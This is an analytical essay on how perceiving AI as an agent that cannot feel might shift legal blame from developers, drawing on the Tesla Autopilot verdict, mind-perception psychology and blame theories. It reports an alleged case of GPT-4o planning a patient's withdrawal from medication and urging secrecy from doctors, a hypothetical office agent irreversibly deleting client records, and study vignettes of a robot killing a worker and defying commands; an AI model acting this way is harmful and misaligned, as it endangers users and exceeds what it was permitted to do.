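# Mind perception and AI liability: whether seeing an AI system as an agent that cannot feel moves blame away from its developers

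## How people judge minds, and how courts divide fault

Mind perception is psychologists' term for people's judgments about an entity's mental capacities, whether or not those judgments are correct. People make them about one another, animals, God, companies and machines, and draw on them when deciding whom to blame for a harm and whom to protect from one. AI liability is about who must pay when an AI system injures someone. In 2019, the psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues claimed that people who see a machine as an agent in its own right may hold its makers less responsible. If that is right, the way jurors perceive an AI system could save money for the firm that built it.

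On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured, as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters.

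McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that he alone caused the crash because his foot on the accelerator overrode the car's cruise control. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, did too little to keep them attentive, and chose a name that oversold the system (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026.

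The jury assigned no share of fault to Autopilot itself, but people readily talk as if the machine were to blame. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) describes a Model S running the stop sign and ramming the couple's SUV. People also talk this way about cars with no automation, so the wording is weak evidence that they blame the system. They are presumably more inclined to blame a system that talks. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the GPT-4o model drew up a 25-day plan for their daughter, who later died, to come off her epilepsy medication, and that it advised her to keep the plan secret from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). People normally blame a person for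 planning and concealment.

Cases of this kind involve a developer, which builds the AI system; a deployer, which offers it to others; a user, who operates it; and a victim. One party can fill two roles. Tesla both built Autopilot and sold it to drivers, and Wan, according to her parents, was both user and victim.

### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used an online survey about 13 characters to test psychologists' traditional assumption that people place minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. Seven of the characters were living humans: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet.

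Respondents compared the characters in pairs. Each survey asked a single question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, and respondents answered on a five-point scale from "much more this one" for one character, through "both equally", to "much more this one" for the other. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys, or about a hundred for each question. People chose their own survey and could take more than one, so the number of respondents may be lower.

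The researchers used these comparisons to compute each character's average score on each capacity. They then ran a factor analysis, which finds a small number of dimensions that explain why some scores rise and fall together. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation, the first for 88% and the second for 8%. Hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage correlated most strongly with the first, which the researchers named experience, meaning the perceived capacity to feel. Self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition and planning correlated with the second, which they named agency, meaning the perceived capacity to plan, exert self-control and act.

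The lopsided percentages describe the factors before rotation, a step in which the analyst turns the axes so that each capacity falls as near as possible to one of them. After rotation, experience and agency each account for about 48% of the variation, so agency matters more than the lopsided percentages suggest. The 48% figures can be calculated from the study's supplement, which lists how strongly each capacity correlates with each rotated factor. The 88% is high because a character who scores high on one capacity tends to score high on the rest. The analysis can distinguish two dimensions because some characters break this pattern. Some capacities do not separate well. Consciousness, for example, correlated 0.71 with experience and 0.69 with agency.

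Adults scored high on both agency and experience, and the dead woman scored high on neither. Respondents saw the infant as having a great deal of experience but little agency, and God as having agency but little experience. They rated Kismet as having some agency and very little experience. Later writers applied this profile, of something that acts but does not feel, to AI systems in general. But the survey described Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picked up social signals from sight and sound and responded with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles", so respondents were not judging a machine that could hold a conversation or drive a car.

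Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong, and so to be held responsible, while moral patiency is the capacity to be wronged or helped. *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, a 2010 review by Waytz, Gray and colleagues, tied these to the two dimensions of mind perception: people assign moral responsibility to entities they think capable of agency, and moral rights to entities they think capable of experience. In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, Kurt Gray gave the insanity defence as an example of the link between agency and responsibility, because the court weighs the agency of someone who has already committed the act.

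The 2007 study's evidence for this pairing comes from two of the personal judgments. In one survey, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and chose which deserved punishment more. Across the characters, deserving punishment correlated strongly with agency (r = 0.82) and only weakly with experience (r = 0.22), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In another survey, respondents chose which character it would be more painful to harm. This judgment correlated strongly with experience (r = 0.85) and only weakly with agency (r = 0.26).

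These are correlations across 13 characters, so each rests on 13 data points, however many people answered the survey. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.49 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82, and about −0.38 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.22. The correlations do not establish that a person who sees more agency in Kismet would punish Kismet more, because a pattern across God, a frog and an accountant may not hold across different people's views of one robot. Part of the link between agency and punishment is also built into the measure, because one of the capacities that define agency is "morality", which the survey described as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing.

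The respondents were mostly young, white and Christian, and they had found the survey through links on psychology websites. The researchers ran 234 comparisons between respondents of different backgrounds and found 23 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about a dozen, so no single difference deserves much weight. For example, Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did, which would matter for picking a jury if it held up.

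For liability, the largest gap is in the punishment question. Respondents compared two characters, supposing that each had killed someone, but were not asked how much of the blame belonged to anyone else, such as the engineers who built Kismet.

### Blame, fault and liability

Blame is a moral judgment that people can make about anything, including a car. Fault is a court's finding that a party failed to meet a legal duty. Liability is a legal obligation to pay. The three often occur together, but a juror can blame something that no court could find at fault, and a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

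In the United States, tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, sets the rules for dividing fault. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan observes that regulation before release is weak and that, until this changes, the common law of torts will largely govern the development of the most advanced systems.

The basic legal claim is negligence, or undue carelessness. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The victim must prove the claim is more likely true than not. Courts examine how carefully the developer designed, tested and maintained the system, and how carefully the user operated it. According to a second Lawfare article, a company owes a duty of care, even without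 a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a bystander who never agreed to any terms of service can sue.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, points out that the plaintiffs tried the Florida case only on strict liability, not negligence. Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was. The jurors still divided the fault between Tesla and McGee.

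Lawyers call this division apportionment. The *Special Verdict Form* from another lawsuit against Tesla, over the death of Walter Huang in 2018, has a blank for each party's percentage of fault, including Caltrans, California's transportation department. The percentages must add up to 100%. This is a fixed-total allocation, so a juror who wants to give the driver ten more percentage points has to take them from someone else. When a psychologist has people rate each party's blame separately, they can raise one rating without lowering another.

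An AI system cannot be one of the parties on such a form because it is not a legal person, and so cannot own money, be sued or owe a duty. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) that deny AI legal personhood, and in March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. But a jury can assign fault to a party who is not a defendant. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs when the jury put 67% of the fault on him.

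Courts use the percentages in two ways. The first, called comparative negligence, is to reduce what a partly careless victim recovers. A victim with a loss of $100,000 who was 30% at fault recovers $70,000. About a dozen states apply this "pure" version at every level of fault, according to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*. More than 30 use a modified version that bars any recovery once the victim's share of fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A few keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim even 1% at fault generally gets nothing.

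In a modified state, small shifts in blame near the threshold have large effects. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). On a $100,000 loss, a victim who is 49.9% at fault can recover $50,100, but one who is 50.1% at fault recovers nothing. The threshold often matters in Autopilot cases because most of the fatal crashes have killed the driver, as Marquette Law School notes. If McGee had been the injured party with a $100,000 loss, his 67% share of the fault would have left him $33,000 in a pure state and nothing in a modified one. The same rules would apply to any fault that jurors assigned to a chatbot user such as Wan.

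The percentages also determine how much each defendant owes the victim. Suppose a bystander who did nothing wrong loses $100,000, and the jury finds the driver 67% at fault and the developer 33%. Under proportionate liability, also called several liability, the developer pays $33,000, and if the driver has no money, the bystander doesn't recover the other $67,000. Under joint and several liability, the bystander may collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover $67,000 from the driver.

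The liability rule determines how much a developer gains when jurors blame someone else. Under proportionate liability, each percentage point of fault that moves from the developer to the driver saves the developer $1,000, whether or not the driver can pay. Under joint and several liability, the shift saves the developer money only if the driver can pay the extra amount. If the driver can pay nothing, the developer bears the whole loss whether its share of fault is 33% or 5%.

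Many states mix the two rules. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of American law, describes five schemes in its volume on apportionment, including one that switches rules at a threshold percentage of responsibility. Under a 2005 West Virginia law, which the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability* summarises, defendants at 30% fault or less owed only their own share. A developer at 33% could therefore have owed the whole $100,000, while one at 30% would at first have owed only $30,000. If the victim was still unpaid after six months, defendants who were at least 10% at fault could have had to cover some of the shortfall.

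In the Florida case, Tesla's share of the compensation matched its share of the fault. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to $23.1 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, to be split between the two plaintiffs, which was not based on the percentages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge had the jurors weigh how much Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had, so moral blame directly affected the amount. The Washington Legal Foundation argues on appeal that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a third party bears the primary responsibility for an injury. If the court accepts that argument, the 67% of the fault that the jurors assigned to McGee will save Tesla the $200 million as well as part of the compensation.

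## The dyadic account: machines as agents that can shield their makers

Blame can move from a company to its machine only if people see the machine as capable of doing wrong. Kurt Gray and his colleagues' theory of dyadic morality could explain how people come to see it that way. Under this theory, people understand wrongdoing as one mind hurting another, and when someone suffers, they look for the mind responsible. A machine that seems to plan and act can fill that role.

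In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a small accounting firm an office agent, in the software industry's sense of a program that carries out computer tasks with little supervision. An employee asks it to free up storage space, and it deletes seven years of records belonging to a client, a self-employed florist. She can no longer prove her expenses to the tax authority and owes thousands of dollars. She could blame the program, the employee, the firm or the developer. The theory is about whether she also sees the program as a moral agent and, if she does, how that affects how much she blames the others.

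### The moral dyad

In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) propose that people judge wrongdoing against a mental template they call the moral dyad, which pairs an agent who intends harm with a patient who suffers it. The roles match the two dimensions of the 2007 survey, since an agent needs agency and a patient needs experience. On this account, an act should seem worse the more the agent seems to intend harm and the more the patient seems to suffer.

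A template is looser than a definition. Most people picture a dog as a furry animal that barks, although some dogs are hairless and basenjis don't bark. Similarly, the standard wrong is harming someone on purpose, although many wrongs lack an obvious victim. When researchers asked about 100 people from various cultures to name a morally wrong act, 51% named killing, rape or some other deliberate harm to a person. The template also depends on what people perceive, so the florist's loss can fit it if she perceives an intention in the office agent, even if the agent has none.

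People who see only a wrongdoer or only a victim tend to look for the other. Gray and colleagues call this dyadic completion and compare it to the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three notched discs in which viewers see a triangle that nobody drew. If no human fits the missing role, people often choose something else. In medieval France, courts tried animals for causing deaths, and one court hanged a pig found next to a dead child. US states with worse health have a larger share of strong believers in God, which the researchers interpret as a search for someone responsible for the suffering. That correlation is weak evidence, because these states also differ from the others in income, age and much else. The pig is a closer parallel to the office agent, which was also at the scene and may be the only culprit the florist can identify.

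### Moral typecasting

In most wrongs, the agent who acts and the patient who is harmed are different people. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, argued that people therefore come to treat the roles as exclusive and carry them over into other situations. The more someone looks like an agent, the less they look like a patient, and vice versa. They tested this mainly on people they approached around a university campus, in shopping centres and at train stations.

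In one study, 78 participants read about two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who had stolen a car together. The men were alike except that Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain. Participants rated who should be held more responsible, from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey), with 4 meaning they couldn't decide. The average was 4.41, so participants held Jeffrey slightly more responsible, although sensitivity to pain has no bearing on car theft.

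The effect also ran the other way, in that people who did more good or more harm seemed less sensitive to pain. Another 42 participants read that Jeffrey took the lead in introducing polluting policies at a company and fired an employee who objected, while Michael played a lesser part. Scalding coffee later spilled on both men, and participants thought Michael felt more pain (3.64 on the same kind of scale). In a version with 50 other participants, Jeffrey led a walkout against such policies, and they also thought Michael felt more pain (3.16).

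Taking charge did not by itself make a person seem less sensitive to pain. When Jeffrey talked Michael into leaving a restaurant without paying, participants thought Jeffrey would feel less pain from a fall. When he talked Michael into booking particular flights, they saw his action as just as intentional but expected no difference in pain. By analogy, people wouldn't typecast an AI office agent as unfeeling for booking flights well, but they might if it ruined a florist's business.

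The study closest to the florist's case put a neutral person next to a victim. Its 76 participants read about David, a science teacher sharing a train cabin with either a decorated Red Cross pilot or a frightened orphan. Terrorists seized the train, and the passengers overthrew them. On a four-point scale, participants gave David more responsibility for the revolt when he travelled with the orphan (2.46) than with the pilot (2.07). They also thought he could withstand more torture when he was with the orphan. David was described the same way in both versions, so the difference came from his companion. If this carries over to machines, the office agent should look more like a moral agent next to a distressed client. But David never appeared alone, so it is unclear whether the orphan raised his apparent agency or the pilot lowered it.

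Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they often asked for direct comparisons because some of the effects were harder to detect without them. This format also limits what their results can show about shielding, because a single answer about whether Michael or Jeffrey is more responsible measures only their relative responsibility. It cannot show whether extra blame for Jeffrey reduced the blame for Michael.

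### Why people might hold a robot responsible

*Holding Robots Responsible* (Bigman, Waytz and colleagues, 2019), a short theoretical article with no new experiment, applied these ideas to machines. Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it can operate for long periods without outside control. Bigman and colleagues argue that ordinary people instead judge autonomy by the mental abilities they perceive in the machine, and that these perceptions determine how responsible it seems. They name five things that should make a robot seem more responsible.

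One is situation awareness. People don't hold a small child responsible for firing a gun if the child doesn't know that guns are dangerous. Similarly, a robot should seem more responsible if it appears to know that its action is harmful. Machines can already appear to know something like this, for example when a military drone classifies a person as a civilian. The office agent would look more aware if it had labelled the florist's folder "tax records, keep" an hour before deleting it.

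Intentionality is another. The researchers doubt that people will attribute desires to robots, but think they will accept that a robot can choose an action because it expects a certain result. People would be more likely to see the office agent this way if a log showed it comparing three ways to free up space and choosing deletion.

How much free will people see in a machine, meaning the ability to do otherwise, should also affect whom they blame. People see less of it in behaviour they can predict. Bigman and colleagues expect neural networks to seem freer than older software because even their programmers find them hard to follow. If a scheduled clean-up script had deleted the records, the florist would probably blame whoever wrote or scheduled it. An office agent that deleted them unexpectedly is more likely to seem to have made its own choice.

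People also see more mind in machines with humanlike faces, bodies or voices, so an office agent that has a name and chats with the staff should attract more blame than the same software operated through a plain menu.

The last item is the capacity to do harm. Machines that can drive, shoot or perform surgery can cause more suffering, and suffering leads people to look for someone who intended it. Bigman and colleagues infer that the more damage robots do, the more intention people will see in them. This is dyadic completion applied to machines, with people judging intention from the outcome. A juror who hears that the florist lost her business should see more intention in the deletion than one who hears that a backup turned up the next morning, although the office agent did the same thing in both cases.

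Bigman and colleagues argue that companies and governments could exploit robots to escape responsibility, and that more autonomy for robots "could mean increasing absolution for their owners". They describe responsibility as "often a zero-sum game" between the proximate agent, who physically does the harm, and the distal agent, who directs it, so blaming one more means blaming the other less. They think this is why excuses can work when soldiers who commit atrocities say they were following orders, or when their officers say they never pulled the trigger. As robots spread, they will more often be the proximate agents, and the humans who program and direct them will be the distal agents.

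The florist's case has at least two distal agents, the accounting firm that directed the office agent and the developer that programmed it. Bigman and colleagues mention both creators and owners but do not say how any relief from blame would be divided between them. A court would have to decide that, and the developer gains little if all of the relief goes to the accounting firm.

### Five predictions

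**Harm should make the machine look more like an agent.** The florist is a suffering patient, and no person obviously meant to hurt her, so dyadic completion should lead her, and anyone who hears her story, to see more planning and intention in the office agent than they would have before the loss. Bigman and colleagues make this prediction explicitly. To test it directly, researchers could describe the same deletion with and without a loss and ask people what the program is capable of.

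**More perceived agency brings more blame on the machine.** They also state this link, which follows from the general pairing of agency with responsibility. There may be other reasons to blame an AI system. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a later experimental paper, points out that blaming a person risks accusing someone innocent, and that the accused may face punishment and criticism. Blaming a machine doesn't carry the same risks, which makes it a convenient target. The employee who typed the request would have a particular interest in blaming it.

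Neither dyadic completion nor typecasting implies the claim in the box, that blaming the machine reduces the blame on its makers. Dyadic completion describes how people find an agent for a harm. Typecasting describes a trade-off within one entity, so the more the office agent looks like a wrongdoer, the less it looks like a victim. Neither idea requires two wrongdoers to divide a fixed amount of blame. The florist could be furious with the program without being any less furious with the developer, just as people condemn both a hired killer and the person who paid him.

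Gray and colleagues allow groups to be agents, so a juror could place the program and its developer in the role together, and the machine need not displace the developer. The train study doesn't show that it would, either. David seemed less responsible next to the pilot than next to the orphan, but Gray and Wegner explained this by proposing that people turn an agent's companion into a patient, and in the florist's case the florist is already the patient.

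Shielding therefore depends on the separate premise that responsibility is zero-sum. Bigman and colleagues claim only that this is "often" true, citing *The Mind Club*, a 2017 book by Wegner and Gray. The 2012 article describes the more specific finding that people blamed a drug company less for raising the price of an important drug through another company than for raising it directly. An intermediary can evidently protect the party behind it, at least when the intermediary is a company. The finding does not show that the missing blame went to the intermediary, or that a program would protect its developer in the same way.

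**An entity that cannot feel gets no sympathy as a victim.** This is an inference from typecasting. Bigman and colleagues discuss feeling when they cover robots' rights, and do not list its absence among the things that raise blame. But according to Gray and colleagues, people blame wrongdoers less when they see them as victims or as overcome by fear or rage. A human clerk who had deleted the records could say that she was exhausted and terrified of her boss. If people think the office agent feels nothing, they have no such reason to be lenient, and it should get more blame for the same act, as the less sensitive car thief did. People should also be less reluctant to punish it. Gray and Wegner asked participants to divide pain-causing pills between pairs of people, and participants gave more to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to a schoolteacher and a radiology technician. "With all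 he's done, I figure he can take the pain," one participant said of the Dalai Lama.

**The shift is largest where no human agent is visible.** This is partly an inference. Gray and colleagues write that people often blame nonhumans when they cannot attribute suffering to a human, and Bigman and colleagues repeat the point for robots. The inference is that the shift grows as human involvement becomes less visible. If the employee had typed an order to delete the florist's folder, people could blame the employee and look no further. If the office agent had run overnight on its own schedule, they would be more likely to blame the program.

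This argument has two problems. Bigman and colleagues include corporations among the agents that people turn to when no person fits, so people could just as well settle on the developer. And if no human seems involved, the developer may have faced little blame anyway, so the machine could attract a great deal of blame without shielding anyone.

### A factory robot as the wrongdoer

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports three experiments relevant to the first three predictions, all with participants in the United States. The participants read about Lucy, who maintained machines at a car-parts factory, and George, a highly intelligent robot that took commands from people and learned from its surroundings. They then rated George's agency and experience from 1 to 7. They also rated how much blame and punishment the robot, the company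 and the developers each deserved.

In the first experiment (276 participants), George crushed Lucy's head and killed her. Some participants read that George had learned it could work faster without her and had hit her intentionally. Others read that it had malfunctioned and failed to recognise her. The only explanation the rest got was that George was not supposed to be in the area that day. In the second experiment (186 participants), George cut one or more of Lucy's fingers, either intentionally or through a malfunction. In the third (151 participants), George stopped taking Lucy's commands and changed the work protocols, which cost the company about 20% of its quarterly profit.

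| What participants read | Agency (1–7) | Experience (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy dies, intentional | 5.53 | 2.65 |
| Lucy dies, no explanation | 5.49 | 2.20 |
| Lucy dies, accidental | 4.76 | 1.82 |
| Minor injury, intentional | 5.49 | 2.82 |
| Minor injury, accidental | 4.99 | 1.94 |
| Company loses profit, intentional | 5.75 | 2.36 |
| Company loses profit, accidental | 5.42 | 2.11 |

The unexplained death gives dyadic completion some support. Participants who read about the woman's death without being told the cause saw as much agency in George as those who read that it killed her on purpose. But they did not conclude that George had meant to kill her, rating the act 2.98 for intention on a seven-point scale, against 6.09 when the story described it as intentional. Participants who read the accident story may have given George a lower agency score because one of the four abilities on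 the scale was recognising someone, and they had just read that George failed to recognise Lucy. The accident story in the second experiment left that detail out, and the gap in agency between the intentional and accidental versions fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

The ratings of George's agency do not fit the idea that suffering makes people see an agent, since a death should then raise them more than a minor injury. They were almost the same for the two intentional injuries, and for the accidents they were a little higher when Lucy was only cut. These comparisons are rough because they are between separate groups of participants. George also did harm in every version, so none of the experiments compared a harmful robot with a harmless one, as needed to test the first prediction.

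When the victim was a company, ratings of George's agency and experience did not differ significantly between the intentional and accidental versions. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba suggest that people attribute a mind to a machine when it threatens human beings, which would fit the dyadic account because a company cannot suffer. But George's agency ratings were no lower in this experiment, and the intentional version had the highest score in the table. The accidental version still described George as making decisions based on its past performance, which probably kept its score high too. The results therefore give little reason to think that people would see the office agent as less of an agent if the client were a corporation instead of a florist.

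Intentional harm increased the blame on George in all three experiments. In the two with a human victim, perceived experience could statistically account for the increase, but perceived agency could not. This counts against the dyadic account, in which agency brings blame and experience brings protection. The finding isn't decisive, because participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, and those who wanted to blame George may have attributed feelings to it for that reason. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba accept this possibility.

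Developers received the most blame in each experiment, followed by the company and then George. When Lucy died, blame on the company and the developers was about the same whether or not George had acted intentionally. In the other two experiments, they received more blame when George acted intentionally, as did George. Participants who saw more mind in George blamed the makers only slightly less, if at all. The strongest such correlation was −0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation. These results count against the third prediction, but no version had a person or an ordinary machine injure Lucy, so it is unknown how much blame the makers would have received without an intelligent robot in the story.

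### Objections to typecasting

A more general objection to the theory is that the dyad is too narrow to cover all of morality, or even all of moral psychology, because people condemn acts that seem to hurt nobody. Gray and colleagues reply that people perceive victims in such cases anyway. In one study they describe, participants identified victims of disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as well as of direct harm. In another, participants who considered flag burning more immoral also rated a stubbed toe or a cut finger as more painful, but did not rate unpleasant foods differently. The researchers compare people who insist that an act is wrong, even when the story rules out any harm, to visitors on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, who are frightened even though they know they are safe. This reply makes the theory hard to refute, because a critic can hardly prove that nobody perceived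 a victim. The dispute matters less for liability, because a claim for compensation starts with someone who says they were harmed.

The 2007 survey also poses a difficulty for typecasting, because agency and experience were separate dimensions in it, so more of one need not mean less of the other. Gray and Wegner answer that the same data allow a different pair of axes. Rotating the original axes by 45 degrees gives one for the sum of agency and experience, or how much mind something has overall, and one for the difference between them, which is what typecasting concerns. This removes the contradiction, but it isn't evidence for typecasting, because an analyst can rotate any two-dimensional solution this way.

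In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) make the more damaging criticism that the 2009 studies measured moral agency mostly with questions about blame, praise and intention, and rarely with questions about the wrongdoer's ability to reason, plan or exercise self-control. When Khamitov and colleagues asked about those abilities, harmful people scored low. In their first study, 60 American adults read about a man named John and rated his agency on a seven-point scale, using items from the 2007 survey. John scored 5.95 when he spent his nights helping the needy, 5.06 when he worked in retail, and 3.35 when he mugged people. The pattern also appeared for a fictional cigarette company, which participants credited with more agency when its cigarettes caused less cancer. The researchers concluded that people mostly infer low agency from the harmful behaviour,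 which they take as a sign of poor reasoning or self-control.

If the same is true of machines, the first prediction is wrong. A juror who hears about the deleted records may decide that the office agent was too stupid to know what it was doing and then blame the developer for selling it. The robot experiments do not settle this, because they compared intentional harm with accidental harm, while Khamitov and colleagues compared harmful people with harmless ones.

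Gray and Wegner partly answered this in their 2009 paper, where participants compared a self-made software executive with a nursing-home worker who was secretly a psychopath. They rated the executive as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and the psychopath as more capable of evil. Another 35 participants, asked which of the two a murderer was more likely to kill, tended to choose the executive. So a person can be less capable in general and still be more of a moral agent, and typecasting may depend only on moral agency. But this answer weakens the argument about machines. Bigman and colleagues infer a robot's responsibility from its apparent ability to understand, choose and act. If greater general ability does not always mean greater moral agency, a more capable office agent will not necessarily attract more blame.

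FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one for the 2009 work. It was part of Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories around the world re-ran published studies. Participants held an adult who harmed a baby more responsible than a baby who harmed an adult, and the effect was slightly larger than in the original (0.95 standard deviations against 0.80). The result is solid, but almost any theory of blame would predict it, because babies do not understand what they are doing.

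Qinyu Xiao, a graduate student at the University of Hong Kong, planned to repeat three of the 2009 studies with larger samples and better measures. In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao argued that the 2009 studies had too few participants, relied on single questions, and had not fully tested whether typecasting works the same way for good and bad deeds. According to the abstract, *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, data collection would begin once a journal had provisionally accepted the design. FORRT lists no result from the replication, so in its record the findings that matter most for machines, about the less sensitive car thief and the teacher beside the orphan, still rest on the original 78 and 76 participants.

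## The rival account: blame follows causes, intentions and duties

The florist could blame the developer without forming any view of the office agent's mind. She might think that a careful company wouldn't sell a program that deletes client records without asking first. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) argue more generally that people judge each party by what it caused, what it intended and what it should have prevented. How much mind a machine seems to have affects how much people blame the machine, but doesn't directly affect what they think its developer should have done.

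### The path model

Malle and colleagues call their theory the path model because people take a different path to blame depending on whether the harm was intentional.

1. People notice an event that breaks a norm, such as the loss of records that an accountant should have kept.
2. They ask whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If a flood destroyed the records, they may be upset, but they have nobody to blame.
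3. If an agent caused the event, they ask whether the agent did so intentionally.
4. If so, they consider the agent's reasons. Self-defence reduces blame, and selfish motives increase it.
5. If not, they ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and whether the agent had the capacity to foresee and stop it. They blame the agent only if they think both were true.

People often skip steps when judging blame. For example, anyone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday knows at once that he didn't mean to and that he should have remembered.

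Experiments from Malle's own laboratory support this order. Participants read about a bad event and could ask questions before deciding who was to blame. When they knew only about the event, they mostly asked what had caused it. When they knew a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional, and when they knew it was, they asked why. The same order appeared when participants had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information.

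There is less evidence about obligation. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that most studies use stories in which the agent plainly had a duty, so few have measured how people assign blame when the duty is in doubt. This gap matters for AI cases because developers seldom intend the harm, and the blame they get should then depend on what people think they were obliged to prevent.

### Culpable control

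Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, proposed a less orderly process in which people assess three kinds of control: whether someone chose the behaviour, whether it caused the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the harm. They also react emotionally to the event and the people in it, then interpret the evidence in a way that justifies blaming whoever they dislike most.

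In an earlier experiment, reported in *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) told participants about a speeding driver who had an accident. They more often named the driver as the main cause of the accident when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that this difference need not reflect bias, because people may assume that a man hiding drugs drives faster and pays less attention. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that blame and causal judgment influence each other.

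If Alicke is right, a juror who dislikes a technology company would see more carelessness in the same facts. Alicke also argues that people can deserve blame for giving up control. A man who causes a fire by locking himself out while an appliance is running can't use the locked door as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets its program choose which files to delete can't easily use the program's choice as an excuse.

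### Why feeling has no role of its own

In the path model, people blame only agents that they think can understand norms, remember them and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Small children and people with some mental illnesses do not meet these conditions. The model does not require the agent to be able to feel pain or pleasure.

Feelings can still affect blame indirectly. Malle and colleagues treat desire as one component of an intentional act, and desire counted towards experience in the 2007 mind survey. A machine that seems to want nothing might therefore seem to act less intentionally. Alicke lists fear and depression among the conditions that reduce a person's control. The culpable control model therefore predicts leniency towards a terrified clerk, as typecasting does, but the reason is that fear impaired her judgment, not that it made her look like a victim.

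### The deleted records

Under the path model, how much people blame the office agent depends on which event they are judging. It deleted the files intentionally and had a fairly good reason, since the employee had asked for more space. It did not intend the florist to lose her proof of expenses, so people would ask whether it could and should have foreseen that loss. If they think it can't understand norms at all, they will treat it as a faulty tool and look for someone else to blame.

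They would also examine the people involved. The employee's blame depends on whether the request to free up space should have included a warning to leave client files alone. The accounting firm had a duty to preserve its clients' records and could have kept a backup.

The developer is in a similar position to the pet owners, parents and managers who receive what Malle and colleagues call vicarious blame. When a dog bites a child in a park, people accept that the owner caused the bite by neglect, because a leash would have prevented it. The developer could have made the program ask before deleting anything, or keep deleted files for a month. It had an obligation to prevent such harm because it built and sold the program, and the capacity to do so because it could test and change it. Neither depends on how intelligent the office agent seems, just as a dog's cleverness doesn't excuse its owner.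 A developer that knows its program makes its own plans may have a stronger obligation, since Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care.

Both accounts allow people to blame the office agent and the developer in the story as it stands, but their predictions differ when the facts change.

| Change to the story | Dyadic account, if blame is zero-sum | Path model |
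|---|---|---|
| A log shows the office agent comparing three ways to free up space | The developer gets less blame | The developer's blame stays the same, unless the log suggests that the developer could not have foreseen the deletion |
| The office agent seems able to feel distress | The office agent gets less blame, so the developer may get more | Neither changes, unless distress seems to have impaired the program's control |
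| The developer ignored earlier reports of deleted files | No specific forecast | The developer gets more blame |

The path model does allow some shielding. Malle and colleagues discuss a 1981 experiment by Fincham and Shultz in which a prankster hid someone's ring in a shampoo bottle and, in some versions, another person used the shampoo and flushed the ring down the drain. When the prankster accidentally dropped the ring down the drain herself, participants rated her blame at 7.9 on a nine-point scale. When the other person flushed it away on purpose, her rating was 5.6. It was also 5.6 when she could not have foreseen what the other person would do, but 7.2 when she could have foreseen an accident. Malle and colleagues attribute the low scores to the prankster having no duty or ability to prevent what happened.

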